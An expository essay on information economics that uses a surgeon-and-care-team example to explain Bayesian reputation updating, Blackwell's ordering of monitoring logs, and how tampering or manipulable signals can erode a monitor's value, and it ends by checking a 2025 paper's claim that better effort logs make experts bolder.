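# Comparing monitoring technologies by Blackwell informativeness, and what closer monitoring of effort does to reputational caution

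## The problem: judging an expert when a failure has two possible causes

Many experts are paid for advice that other people carry out. Economists who model such advice treat the expert's reputation as an asset that rises with good results and falls with bad ones, which the expert takes into account when deciding what to recommend. Some of them study whether the expert will recommend more or fewer risky projects if outsiders get a better record of how people carried out the advice, such as an audit trail or a compliance log. To compare records, economists often use an order that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in the early 1950s. In this order, one record is at least as informative as another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second.

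A surgeon examines a patient with a damaged shoulder, studies the scans and recommends an operation instead of conservative care, which would mean physiotherapy, painkillers and time. The patient agrees, and nurses, therapists and the patient then have weeks of work to do, from preparation before the operation to exercises and medication afterwards. Three months later the shoulder is no better. The surgeon may have misread the case, so that no amount of care could have made the operation work, or the operation may have been the right choice and the patient skipped the exercises. The people deciding whether to trust this surgeon again know only that the operation failed, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

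*Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) uses surgery as its main application, but its terms fit other kinds of advice too. The surgeon is the *expert*. Operating is the *risky option* and conservative care is the *safe option*. The care team and the patient are the *implementers*, and *effort*, written e, is how hard they work at carrying out the advice. *Reputation*, written π, is the probability that the public (referring doctors, managers and future patients) assigns to the expert having high ability. If the surgeon recommends the safe option, nobody learns how the operation would have gone, and in the simplest version of the model the surgeon's reputation does not change.

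Hospital data suggest that both causes of failure are common and that even insiders have trouble separating them. Suliburk, Buck and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Human Performance Deficiencies Associated With Surgical Adverse Events*, followed 5,365 operations at three hospitals and reviewed 188 adverse events. They found 192 human errors across 106 of these events. Of these errors, 51.0 percent were in execution and 28.6 percent in planning or problem solving. Half of the 106 events involved more than one error, and when reviewers could identify which came first, it was most often a planning error. So a bad plan may lead to a slip in the operating room. These data fit the model only loosely, because the model assigns advice and execution to different people, while many of the execution errors were presumably the surgeon's own.

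Care on the ward after the operation also matters. According to *The Perioperative Surgical Home*, American hospitals with very high and very low surgical mortality reported similar rates of complications in 2005–2007, but 21.4 percent of patients with major complications died in the high-mortality hospitals, compared with 12.5 percent in the low-mortality hospitals. Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026), in *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, found that the odds of such deaths were 3.1 times as high in the worst Swiss hospitals as in the best, after adjusting for differences between patients. Yet differences between hospitals explained only about 3.4 percent of the variation in who died, so one bad outcome is weak evidence about the team.

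### How one outcome changes a reputation

A numerical example shows how much a failure should count against an expert. Suppose there are two kinds of surgeon. When an able surgeon recommends an operation, it is the right treatment 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a less able surgeon. Both kinds recommend operations equally often, so a patient can't tell them apart by the recommendation alone. The wrong operation always fails. The right operation always succeeds if the implementers make a full effort (e = 1) and succeeds half the time if they make half an effort (e = 0.5). They make a full effort in 60 percent of cases and half an effort in the other 40 percent, whichever kind of surgeon they work with.

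A right operation therefore succeeds with probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. An able surgeon's operations succeed 72 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8) and fail 28 percent. A less able surgeon's succeed 48 percent of the time and fail 52 percent.

The public starts out thinking it equally likely that the surgeon is able or less able, so π = 0.5. Then the operation fails. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the belief after new evidence:

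P(able | failure) = P(failure | able) × P(able) / P(failure)

= 0.28 × 0.5 / (0.28 × 0.5 + 0.52 × 0.5) = 0.14 / 0.40 = 0.35.

The surgeon's reputation falls from 0.50 to 0.35. After a success the same calculation gives 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60.

In the rule's odds form, which Liang (2022) sets out in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here a failure multiplies the odds that the surgeon is able by 28/52, or 7/13. The resulting probability depends heavily on the starting odds. In Liang's example, a medical test comes up positive for 95 percent of people with a condition and 5 percent of people without it. If only 1 percent of people have the condition, someone who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than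 ill. Starting odds likewise protect an established surgeon. The failure that lowered the unknown surgeon's reputation by 0.15 would lower a reputation of 0.9 by only about 0.07, provided the implementers behaved the same way for both.

### Why the average does not move, and for whom

Before the operation, the public expects a success with probability 0.6 and a failure with probability 0.4. Its expected posterior is

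0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.36 + 0.14 = 0.50,

exactly where it started. This is the *martingale property*: a Bayesian's expected future belief equals the present one. Counting heads shows why. Take 1,000 surgeons, 500 of them able. The outcomes sort them into a group of 600 successes, 360 of them by able surgeons, and a group of 400 failures, 140 of them by able surgeons. Sorting people into groups does not change how many able ones there are. Liang gives the intuition as a question: someone who expects new information to change their mind in a particular direction ought to have changed it already.

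The property holds when the expectation is calculated with the probabilities of the person whose belief it is, and the surgeon's probabilities may well differ from the public's. A surgeon who knows they are able expects a success with probability 0.72, and so expects the public's posterior to average 0.72 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.35 = 0.53. A surgeon who knows they are less able expects 0.47. Knowing the particular case also changes what the surgeon expects. If the scans leave the surgeon 95 percent sure that the operation is right, the chance of success is 0.76 and the expected posterior is 0.54. If the scans leave the surgeon only 50 percent sure, the expected posterior is 0.45.

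*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves a general result of this kind about two people with different starting beliefs. Each expects new evidence to pull the other's belief towards their own, and expects more informative evidence to pull it further. The theorem needs some ordering conditions, but these always hold when there are only two possibilities, such as able and less able. Anyone who uses the martingale property to predict what an expert will do therefore has to check whether the expert shares the public's odds, because an expert with private evidence usually does not.

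### What a gamble on reputation is worth

An operation is therefore a gamble on the surgeon's reputation. The gamble is fair by the public's odds, with a 60 percent chance that reputation rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and a 40 percent chance that it falls to 0.35. Whether the surgeon likes a fair gamble depends on the *value of reputation*, V, which is what each level of reputation is worth to them now and later in income, referrals or esteem.

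Three versions of V, in arbitrary units, give three different answers:

| Shape of V | V at 0.35 | V at 0.50 | V at 0.60 | Expected V if the surgeon operates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 35 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Concave | 40 | 70 | 80 | 64 |
| Convex | 40 | 50 | 70 | 58 |

If V is a straight line, the gamble is worth exactly what the surgeon already has. A concave V flattens as reputation rises, so the drop to 0.35 lowers V by 30 units while the rise to 0.60 adds only 10. The surgeon would rather keep the 70 units than take a gamble worth 64 on average. A convex V gets steeper as reputation rises, and the surgeon gains 8 units on average by gambling. *Jensen's inequality* is the general result that the expected value of V is at most V of the expected reputation when V is concave, and at least that when V is convex. The 6 units lost in the concave case are the *Jensen loss*.

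V could plausibly be concave or convex. A surgeon with a secure post and a mortgage has more to lose than to gain, which suggests a concave V. A surgeon competing for a single prestigious chair may care only about reaching the top, which would make V convex over much of its range.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show how much the spread of beliefs can matter when their average is fixed. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge starts with a 30 percent probability of guilt, so without an investigation the judge acquits. The prosecutor can design an investigation that leaves the judge certain of innocence with probability 0.4 and at a 50 percent probability of guilt with probability 0.6. The average is still 30 percent, but the judge now convicts 60 percent of the time. More generally,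 they show that someone whose payoff is convex in another person's belief does best to disclose everything, and someone whose payoff is concave does best to disclose nothing. Their model assumes that the two people start with the same beliefs, whereas the surgeon and the public start with different ones.

### Caution, and what a record of effort could do to it

The surgeon has private evidence and must decide how strong it has to be. The *cutoff* is the weakest evidence on which the surgeon will still recommend the operation. If only reputation matters, the surgeon breaks even when

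chance of success = loss from failure / (gain from success + loss from failure),

with gains and losses measured in V. On the figures in the table, the straight-line surgeon needs a 60 percent chance of success, the concave one 75 percent and the convex one 33 percent. A right operation succeeds 80 percent of the time, so the concave surgeon must be about 94 percent sure that the operation is right, compared with 75 percent on the straight line. Now suppose the patient would be better off having the operation whenever its chance of success is above one half. Between 50 and 75 percent the concave surgeon advises against an operation that the patient ought to have. Holding back worthwhile risky advice in order to protect a reputation is *reputational conservatism*.

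In the 2025 model the term has a narrower meaning: a cutoff that rises with reputation, so that the best-regarded surgeons are the most reluctant to operate. Part of the reasoning is that a team works harder for a surgeon it trusts, which makes a failure harder to blame on the team's effort. In the numbers above, a surgeon at 0.9 whose team always makes a full effort gains 0.03 from a success and loses 0.21 from a failure. A surgeon at 0.5 whose team always makes half an effort gains 0.10 and loses 0.06. Failure is also much rarer for the trusted surgeon, so the larger loss does not translate directly into greater caution. With a straight-line V, the required confidence that the operation is right rises from 75 percent for the unknown surgeon to 87 percent for the trusted one. These are also the public's own estimates in the two cases. A surgeon who cares only about reputation, and values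 it in a straight line, has to be at least as sure as the public, and the public is surer when the surgeon is trusted.

The cutoff does not always rise with reputation. In the companion paper *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) show that it rises if the penalty for a visible failure grows enough with reputation, relative to the reward for a visible success. They also give examples in which this condition fails and the cutoff can fall instead. In *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, Lukyanov and Vlasova add that an adviser with a low reputation who is close to losing all clients may gamble on a success that would restore the business.

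The companion paper starts by observing that senior experts seem to propose risky moves less often than juniors but succeed more often when they do. This is suggestive at best, because better judgement or a harder-working team would also raise the success rate. In medicine, the review *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns that publishing results may make surgeons more conservative with borderline or high-risk patients, even when those patients stand to benefit most.

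Now suppose the hospital keeps an accurate, public log of what the implementers did, such as whether the team followed the protocol and how many therapy sessions the patient attended. Assume the log doesn't change their behaviour. The public's judgment of a failed operation then depends on the effort logged. If the log shows half effort, an able surgeon would have failed 55 percent of the time and a less able one 70 percent. These rates are close, so the failure is weak evidence about ability, and the surgeon's reputation falls only to 0.44. If the log shows full effort, the rates are 10 and 40 percent, and the reputation falls to 0.20. Without the log, it would have fallen to 0.35 in both cases. A success raises it to 0.60 with or without the log, because effort increases both kinds of surgeon's chances of success in the same proportion.

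The log can therefore make a failure less or more damaging to the surgeon's reputation, and the surgeon has to give advice before knowing which. Of the 400 failures per 1,000 operations, 250 follow half effort and 150 follow full effort, so the posterior after a failure still averages 0.35 under the public's odds. A surgeon with private evidence may assign different odds to the two log readings, and may not value the rise to 0.44 and the fall to 0.20 in proportion to their size. The implementers might also work differently once they know someone is keeping a record. Lukyanov and Vlasova concluded in 2025 that a more informative record of effort lowers the cutoff and so makes experts bolder. The question is whether that conclusion follows, and when a better record would instead make the surgeon more cautious.

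## The mathematical theorem: when one audit trail is more informative than another

Whether a better record of effort makes surgeons bolder depends on what "better" means. Suppose a hospital can choose between three logs of how hard a team worked on a case. Effort was either high or low, and each log contains a single entry, "compliant" or "non-compliant". Each log is a *monitor*, a rule that gives the probability of each report (here, the entry) in each state of the world (here, high or low effort). Statisticians call a monitor an experiment.

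Log A reads "compliant" in 90 percent of high-effort cases and 20 percent of low-effort cases. A clerk produces log B by copying log A, but writes the opposite entry one time in five, regardless of the team's effort. Log B therefore reads "compliant" in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of high-effort cases and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of low-effort cases. Log C, kept by an inspector, reads "compliant" in all high-effort cases and half of low-effort cases.

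A manager who starts out thinking high and low effort equally likely can use Bayes' rule on each entry. After "compliant" in log A, the probability of high effort is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.818. After "non-compliant" it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 0.111. The same calculation for the other two logs gives:

| Log | "Compliant" after high effort | "Compliant" after low effort | Share of all cases marked "compliant" | P(high effort) after "compliant" | P(high effort) after "non-compliant" |
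|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.818 | 0.111 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.698 | 0.277 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0 |

In every row, the average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each entry occurs, is 0.5, as the martingale property requires. The logs differ in how far they move the manager's belief from 0.5 and in which direction they move it furthest.

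### What Blackwell proved

Log B is a *garbling* of log A: someone who has only A can produce B by adding noise that doesn't depend on effort. In symbols, for each entry b in log B,

P(B reads b | effort) = sum over A's entries a of P(A reads a | effort) × M(b | a),

where M(b | a) is the chance that the clerk writes b on seeing a. The clerk's habits M must be the same after high and low effort. A clerk who covered up for lazy teams would be adding noise that depends on the state, and the result would not count as a garbling.

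Blackwell's theorem covers any two monitors A and B with finitely many states, and holds that three statements are equivalent:

1. B is a garbling of A.
2. Whatever the decision, the payoffs and the starting beliefs, a person who reads A before acting can expect to do at least as well as one who reads B.
3. A's posteriors are a *mean-preserving spread* of B's. That is, one can get from B's posteriors to A's by adding further movements that average zero.

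When these statements hold, A is at least as informative as B in the *Blackwell order*. The theorem is useful because we can prove the second statement, which covers infinitely many decisions, by finding one table of probabilities that satisfies the first.

Naming the theorem after David Blackwell slightly overstates his contribution. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took the second statement from unpublished work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved that the garbling condition implies better decisions for any number of states, but proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse in general for monitors with finitely many reports. Blackwell (1953) acknowledged their result in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof, and removed the restriction to finitely many reports.

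### Why the three statements are equivalent

Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, sets out a proof for finite monitors in which garbling implies more spread-out posteriors, these imply better decisions, and better decisions imply garbling.

A manager who reads "compliant" in log B, the garbled copy of log A, puts the probability of high effort at 0.698. If the clerk then shows the manager A's original entry, it reads "compliant" with probability 0.55 × 0.8 / 0.53 = 0.83, which raises the manager's estimate to 0.818, and "non-compliant" with probability 0.17, which lowers it to 0.111. The average is 0.83 × 0.818 + 0.17 × 0.111 = 0.698, the same as the estimate from B alone. A manager who had read "non-compliant" in B would move from 0.277 to 0.818 with probability 0.23 and to 0.111 with probability 0.77, and the average would again be unchanged. The original entries therefore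 split each of B's posteriors into A's two posteriors without changing the mean. The same thing happens with any garbling, because a reader who has the original learns nothing more about effort from the copy.

If p is the probability of high effort, each action's expected payoff is a straight line in p. The manager picks the best action at each p, so the manager's payoff follows the highest of these lines and is therefore convex in p. By Jensen's inequality, spreading out the posteriors can raise the manager's average payoff but never lower it. The payoff is convex because the manager can change course after reading the log, not because the manager likes risk. A surgeon whose reputation depends on the log has no such choice, and the value of reputation, V, may well be concave.

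The hard step is proving that if A is at least as good as B in every decision, then B is a garbling of A. For each decision, there is some way of acting on A that does as well as acting on B, but it could differ from one decision to the next. A garbling requires a single rule for turning A's records into B's that works for all decisions.

Börgers closes this gap with a game between two players, who might be called a forger and a critic. The forger chooses how to turn A's entries into an imitation of B. The critic chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each combination of entry and true state. The critic's payoff is the expected loss from the imitation minus the expected loss from the real B, added up over the states, and the forger's payoff is the negative of that. By a standard theorem, such a game has an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

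Now suppose that A is at least as good as B in every decision. Any choice of losses by the critic defines a decision problem, and the best way of acting on A in that problem is a forgery. So whatever the losses, the forger can find an imitation that does no worse than B. The critic therefore wins nothing in equilibrium, and the forger's equilibrium imitation holds the critic to zero or less against every choice of losses. If that imitation differed from B, some entry would appear too often in some state, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1 and a shortfall in one entry means an excess in another. The critic could then win by putting a loss of 1 on that entry in that state and 0 everywhere else. So the imitation matches B exactly, and the forger's method is the garbling.

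Liang gives a geometric version of the same step, based on a proof by Henrique de Oliveira. If B lay outside the set of what can be made from A, a flat surface would separate B from that set, and its tilt would describe a decision in which B does better than A.

### Two good logs that nobody can rank

When there are two states and each monitor has two possible reports, Blackwell's 1951 paper gives a quick test. One monitor is at least as informative as another exactly when its two posteriors lie at or outside the other's. Log A's posteriors are 0.111 and 0.818, and log B's are 0.277 and 0.698, so A is more informative, and a hospital that has it does not need B for any use. Liu (2026) points out in *Blackwell Boundaries* that people can deliberately degrade a rich log, whereas a poor log may not support every policy that a richer one would.

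Log C's posteriors run from 0 to 0.667. Their minimum and maximum are both lower than A's, so neither log is a garbling of the other. Log C always reads "compliant" after high effort, while both of A's entries sometimes occur then. Garbling A to produce C would therefore require changing both entries to "compliant", and the result would always read "compliant" after low effort too, unlike C. Garbling C to produce A would require keeping 90 percent of C's "compliant" entries to match A after high effort. That alone would leave "compliant" in 45 percent of low-effort cases, compared with only 20 percent in A.

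Each log can support a decision that the other can't. Suppose hospital rules allow a sanction only if the manager is at least 95 percent certain that effort was low. With log A, the manager can be at most 88.9 percent certain, while a "non-compliant" entry in log C proves that effort was low. Now suppose the hospital pays a bonus only if the manager is at least 80 percent certain that effort was high. The manager can be 81.8 percent certain after a "compliant" entry in log A, but only 66.7 percent certain after one in log C.

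A sanction that gains 1 when deserved and loses 19 when undeserved breaks even at the 95 percent threshold. With log C, the hospital sanctions a quarter of all teams, all deservedly, and gains 0.25 per case. Log A is worth nothing for deciding sanctions. A bonus that gains 1 when deserved and loses 4 when undeserved breaks even at the 80 percent threshold. For deciding bonuses, log A is worth 0.45 − 4 × 0.10 = 0.05 per case, and log C is worth nothing.

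Blackwell's 1953 paper describes the two-state case by the two errors a test can make, which here are accusing a team that worked hard and missing one that didn't. A hospital that sanctions every "non-compliant" entry in log A wrongly accuses 10 percent of hard-working teams and catches 80 percent of low-effort teams. It could halve both figures by sanctioning a random half of those entries. With log C, it catches 50 percent of low-effort teams and accuses nobody wrongly. C catches more low-effort teams than A when the hospital wrongly accuses fewer than one in 15 hard-working teams, and A catches more above that rate.

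A single number can't settle which log is better for every purpose. Mutual information, for instance, measures how much a log reduces uncertainty on average, and it is 0.40 bits for A, 0.31 for C and 0.13 for B. Cheng and Kim (2024), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, argue that any such measure should at least respect the Blackwell order. They show that a smooth measure does so if it falls whenever somebody replaces a small share of one report with another regardless of the state, provided that relabelling or splitting reports leaves it unchanged. Mutual information and many other measures meet these conditions. But any such measure either ranks A and C or scores them equally, even though the Blackwell order doesn't rank them, and a hospital that chose A for its higher mutual information couldn't sanction anyone.

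The statistician Lucien Le Cam's measure, *deficiency*, is more useful to a hospital that doesn't yet know what it will use the log for. It is the smallest error with which one monitor can imitate another. Starting from A, the best imitation of C changes 44 percent of the "non-compliant" entries to "compliant" and comes within 5.6 percentage points of C's probabilities in both states. Starting from C, the best imitation of A is off by 16.7 points. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, a user therefore loses at most 0.056 on average by having A instead of C, and at most 0.167 by having C instead of A, so A is the safer choice. These limits apply only on that scale, where the sanction's gain of 0.25 per case shrinks to 0.0125 because a wrongful sanction does much more harm than a deserved one does good.

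The hospital could also keep both logs and consult whichever suits the decision. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) extends Blackwell's theorem and Le Cam's measure to sets of monitors. Suppose a rival log uses A's method on odd days and C's on even days, with each entry showing which method was used. Neither A nor C alone is better than this rival in every decision, but a hospital that can choose between A and C after learning what it has to decide always does at least as well as it would with the rival. Wang proves that a set of monitors does at least as well as a rival in every decision exactly when some lottery over the set, with the result of the draw shown as in this example, is at least as informative as the rival.

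### How little it takes to lose the ranking

The Blackwell order does not rank logs A and C, perhaps unsurprisingly, since they have different strengths. It also fails to rank some pairs in which one monitor looks plainly better. Renou and Venel (2024), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, recall an example from the statistician Erich Lehmann that can be applied to time sheets. The order does not rank two sheets that record a patient's exercise time, one to within 20 minutes either way and the other to within 30, when every error in each range is equally likely.

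To simulate the worse sheet using the better one, someone would have to add noise that turns errors spread evenly over 40 minutes into errors spread evenly over 60. Noise can double the width of an even spread, because adding or subtracting half the width, with equal odds, puts two copies of the spread side by side. But two 40-minute copies must overlap to fit into 60 minutes, which makes errors in the middle more likely, and no other noise produces an even spread over 60 minutes.

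A similar problem arises with three states instead of two. Suppose patients do too little exercise, the right amount or too much, and log D marks them as "active" with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. Log E does so with probability 0.4, 0.51 and 0.6, so it is barely better than tossing a coin. Yet E is not a garbling of D, because any garbling of D must give the middle group a probability exactly halfway between the other two, which here would be 0.5. Blackwell used a monitor like D in 1951 to show how demanding the order is with more than two states.

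The theorem implies that E does better than D in at least one decision. Suppose the three groups are equally large, and a physiotherapist can call patients in for advice, gaining 1 for each patient who did too little or too much and losing 2 for each who did the right amount. Calling patients in after either entry in log D gains nothing on average. Calling them in after "not active" in log E gains an average of (0.6 − 2 × 0.49 + 0.4)/3 per patient, or about two-thirds of a unit per hundred patients. Even an advantage this small is enough for the order to leave D and E unranked.

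### Orders that rank more pairs

Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, concluded that requiring an advantage in every decision was too strict, and proposed considering only *monotone* decisions. In these, states and actions have a natural order, and higher actions pay off better in higher states, as when a hospital pays larger bonuses for more effort. The physiotherapist's decision is not monotone, because calling patients in pays off at both ends of the scale but not in the middle.

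Lehmann's order applies to monitors whose higher reports are always evidence of higher states. Cheng and Kim, following earlier work by Kim, describe it as a looser form of garbling in which the noise may depend on the state. The noise must be at least as likely to produce high reports in low states as in high ones, so it can only weaken the link between reports and states. This looser condition is enough to rank log D above log E and the 20-minute time sheet above the 30-minute one. However, someone who wants to call in patients at both extremes can no longer rely on the ranking. With only two states, Lehmann's order coincides with Blackwell's, so it does not help compare A and C.

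Another approach is to compare monitors over many cases. Two observations from one monitor can be more informative than two from another even when the same is not true of single observations, which answers a question Blackwell asked in 1951. Suppose a team's effort is always high or always low, and a manager who thinks both equally likely watches it over several cases. A *steady* log is right 90 percent of the time. A *patchy* log is blank half the time, whatever the effort, and always right otherwise. For a single case, neither log is more informative than the other, because the steady one allows better guesses but only the patchy one can make the manager certain. Over three cases, a manager who guesses from the steady log is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 6.3 percent for the patchy log. Over twelve cases, the error rates are 0.030 percent for the steady log and 0.012 percent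 for the patchy one. The patchy log now does better because the manager is wrong only if all twelve entries are blank and the resulting guess is incorrect.

In this example the patchy log eventually wins for every use. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, worked out when that happens with two states. Their answer uses the *Rényi divergences*, a family of numbers that measure how differently a monitor behaves in the two states. For a number t other than 1,

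R(t) = log( sum over reports s of p(s)^t × q(s)^(1 − t) ) / (t − 1),

where p(s) is the probability of report s in the true state and q(s) its probability in the other. Larger values of t give more weight to reports that strongly favour the truth. The divergences of independent cases add up, so a comparison that holds for one case holds for a thousand. Mu and colleagues prove that, for nearly all pairs of monitors in which no single report is conclusive, one is more informative in all large enough samples exactly when its divergences are higher for every positive t, whichever state is true.

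This approach guarantees nothing about small samples, and a ranking that holds at one sample size can fail at a larger one. Mu and colleagues mention a patchy log that is blank half the time and right in 80 percent of its other entries. Two cases from it outrank two cases from a log that is right 69.5 percent of the time, but three cases from the patchy log don't outrank three from the other. They also show that, under essentially the same condition on the divergences, a third, independent source of information can make two monitors comparable that weren't before, so whether one log outranks another may depend on what else is in the file.

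Logs A and C stay unranked no matter how many cases the manager sees. Only log C can prove that effort was low, but n consecutive "compliant" entries multiply the odds of high effort by 4.5 to the power n in log A and by only 2 to the power n in log C.

With three or more states, the large-sample question has no such simple answer. Mu and colleagues had proposed conditions they hoped would be enough, but Liu proved in 2026 that they are not. Liu's counterexample has three states and two possible reports. Two likelihood ratios describe each possible batch of n reports. For the first monitor, these ratios multiply to (16/25)^n, so all its batches lie on one curve, and any mixture of different batches lies above it. The second monitor has a batch on the curve at a point where the first has none. Adding noise to the first monitor's reports cannot produce that batch, so the first monitor does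 not outrank the second for any n, even though it meets all the proposed conditions.

*Weighted Garbling* (Kim and Obara, 2026) also compares monitors on a single case, but the better monitor need only guarantee a share of the other's value. In a weighted garbling, the forger may first reweight the reports, using weights that don't depend on the state, and then add noise as usual. When monitors have finitely many reports, monitor A beats monitor B if each of B's posteriors is a mixture of A's, so with two states only the most extreme posteriors matter. Blackwell's order also depends on how often each posterior occurs.

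By this test the patchy log beats the steady one. The manager can fill in a quarter of the patchy log's blanks by tossing a coin. Together with the half of cases that already have an entry, these make up 62.5 percent of the total, and in them the patchy log is right 90 percent of the time, just like the steady log. In the remaining cases the manager does what they would have done without a log. So the patchy log is worth at least 62.5 percent as much as the steady one in every decision. Its value is exactly at this minimum when the decision is to guess the team's effort, since the patchy log raises accuracy from 50 to 75 percent and the steady log raises it from 50 to 90. Neither A nor C has such a guarantee relative to the other, because each is worthless for something that the other can do.

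Kim and Obara also consider a person who can repeat the same observation many times, while the state keeps changing, before making one irreversible choice. They show that, given enough time, a monitor that is better in the weighted sense is better for every such decision, apart from some extreme starting beliefs, because occasional strong evidence is more useful to someone who can wait for it.

Recent work has added orders for particular purposes. Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, ranks monitors by what an employer can achieve by tying pay to their reports, and finds three orders, all weaker than Blackwell's. The strictest, which compares the cost of the incentives, is the same as Blackwell's when there are two states. *Elicitability* (2025) ranks monitors by how well they allow someone to reward honest reports of beliefs, and notes that some noise that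 always hampers learning doesn't harm incentives if payments can be large enough. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) compares monitors for people who have no starting beliefs about the states and judge each option by its worst case. The last two orders rank every pair that Blackwell's does, as well as some additional pairs.

Blackwell's order remains the benchmark partly because it can be stated in terms of either decisions or noise. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) shows that the other orders that can be stated both ways are those that compare monitors by a family of value functions containing the point-by-point maximum of any two of its members. Convex functions have this property, which is also why the manager's payoff curve was convex in the proof.

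### Cost, timing and tampering

The hospital may be right to choose a lower-ranked log, because the ranking compares only what people can do with the reports, not what the logs cost. A manager who has to judge whether effort was high or low is right 85 percent of the time with log A, 75 percent with C and 71 percent with B. If each correct judgement is worth £100, the manager should pay at most £14 more per case for A than for B. A manager interested only in the 95 percent sanction should pay nothing for either log. If the hospital bases pay on the log, the cost also depends on how workers feel about risk.

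Reports can also arrive too late. Renou and Venel study people who have to act repeatedly as information comes in. In one of their examples, which has two equally important periods, one source is silent in the first period and reveals the truth in the second, while the other is right 7 times out of 12 from the start and never improves. The late source is equivalent here to one that is blank half the time, like the patchy log, and it outranks the early source for every decision. It would still do so if the early source were right up to 75 percent of the time. The theorem does not rank a hospital's perfect audit at the end of treatment against a log that is 90 percent accurate from the first day.

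The most serious gap arises when the people being monitored can alter the record. The calculations above took the logs' probabilities as fixed. Suppose that teams which made little effort can get into log A and change some of their "non-compliant" entries to "compliant", and that the hospital's alternative is a tamper-proof sensor no more accurate than log B. Once those teams rewrite more than about 24 percent of their bad entries, A no longer outranks the sensor. Once they rewrite more than about 67 percent, the sensor outranks A. If they rewrite three-quarters, A's posteriors are 0.529 and 0.333, which both lie between the sensor's 0.698 and 0.277. The comparison therefore needs the probabilities that hold after people have got used to the log, and these can't be measured in a trial that nobody had a reason to cheat on.

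A more accurate log may also give people more reason to tamper with it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) describes how people manipulate their data more when decisions respond more strongly to it, which makes the data less informative.

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) shows that reducing the noise in a signal can make it less useful when the party being monitored can manipulate it. In the paper's model, an investor watches a start-up's noisy performance figures and occasionally or frequently has the opportunity to withdraw funding. A bad start-up can inflate its figures, at a cost, to look like a good one. If opportunities to withdraw are frequent and the figures are almost free of noise, a bad start-up would be exposed quickly if it didn't inflate them, so it does so nearly all the time. Because the investor knows this, the figures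 leave the investor no better off than having none at all, and moderately noisy figures would be more useful. If opportunities to withdraw are rare, the start-up has less to gain from inflating its figures, and clearer figures do help the investor.

Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, let the person in charge choose the test. An employer has a new worker on probation and can look for successes, which only real or imitated diligence produces, or for failures, which only slacking produces. A bad worker can imitate a good one at a cost, and will do so unless

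(rate of passes × gain from passing) + (rate of failures × loss from failing) ≤ cost of imitation.

Beyond that point the bad worker behaves like a good one and the test reveals nothing. The cost of imitation therefore limits how hard the employer can usefully test, and Cetemen and Dilmé call this limit an information budget. Suppose that at some moment passing would gain the worker 10, failing would cost 5, and imitation costs 1 a month. An employer who looks only for successes can use a test that a good worker passes at most once in ten months on average. An employer who looks only for failures can use one that catches a slacking worker at most once in five months on average. If imitation is cheap enough and probation expensive enough, the employer does best to hire or dismiss the worker at once, without a test.

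## Checking the proof: whose probabilities, unknown effort and the shape of V

In *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, Lukyanov and Vlasova argue that a better effort log makes experts bolder because it spreads out the reputations that can follow a failure while leaving their average unchanged. The expert gains from this spread if V is convex. A success raises reputation by the same amount whatever the effort, so the log doesn't affect reputation after a success, and recommending the risky project becomes more attractive. The argument also requires that the public learn something new from the log and that the expert expect the same average reputation as the public. The examples below test these three conditions, using new calculations that are not from Lukyanov and Vlasova's paper.

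### A log of effort that everyone can already work out

In the model, an implementer sees the recommendation and the expert's reputation, then works until the marginal cost of effort equals the marginal increase in the chance of success. Suppose a recommended project is good 80 percent of the time if the expert is able and 50 percent of the time if the expert is less able (p_H = 0.8 and p_L = 0.5 in the paper's notation), and the expert's reputation is 0.5 once the recommendation is public. The public and the implementer then both believe the project is good with probability 0.65. A good project succeeds with probability equal to the effort e, and a bad one always fails. If effort costs e²/2, its marginal cost is e, so the implementer chooses e = 0.65.

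Anyone who knows the expert's reputation and the cost of effort can do the same sum. After a failure, the public's probability that the expert is able is therefore

(1 − 0.65 × 0.8) / [(1 − 0.65 × 0.8) + (1 − 0.65 × 0.5)] = 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.675) = 0.416.

If the public also sees a log that reads "compliant" nine times in ten at this level of effort, the result doesn't change. The entry is equally likely whether the expert is able or not, so it multiplies both 0.48 and 0.675 by 0.9, and the answer is still 0.416. A perfectly accurate log would read 0.65 every time and would also leave the answer unchanged. The Blackwell order compares monitors for every starting belief, including complete certainty about effort, under which no log is informative.

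In the model as it stands, a better log has no effect on the cutoff. This is consistent with Lukyanov and Vlasova's proposition, where they claim only that the cutoff does not rise. But in their proof they wrongly add that the cutoff strictly falls whenever the log becomes strictly more informative and the expert sometimes recommends the risky project.

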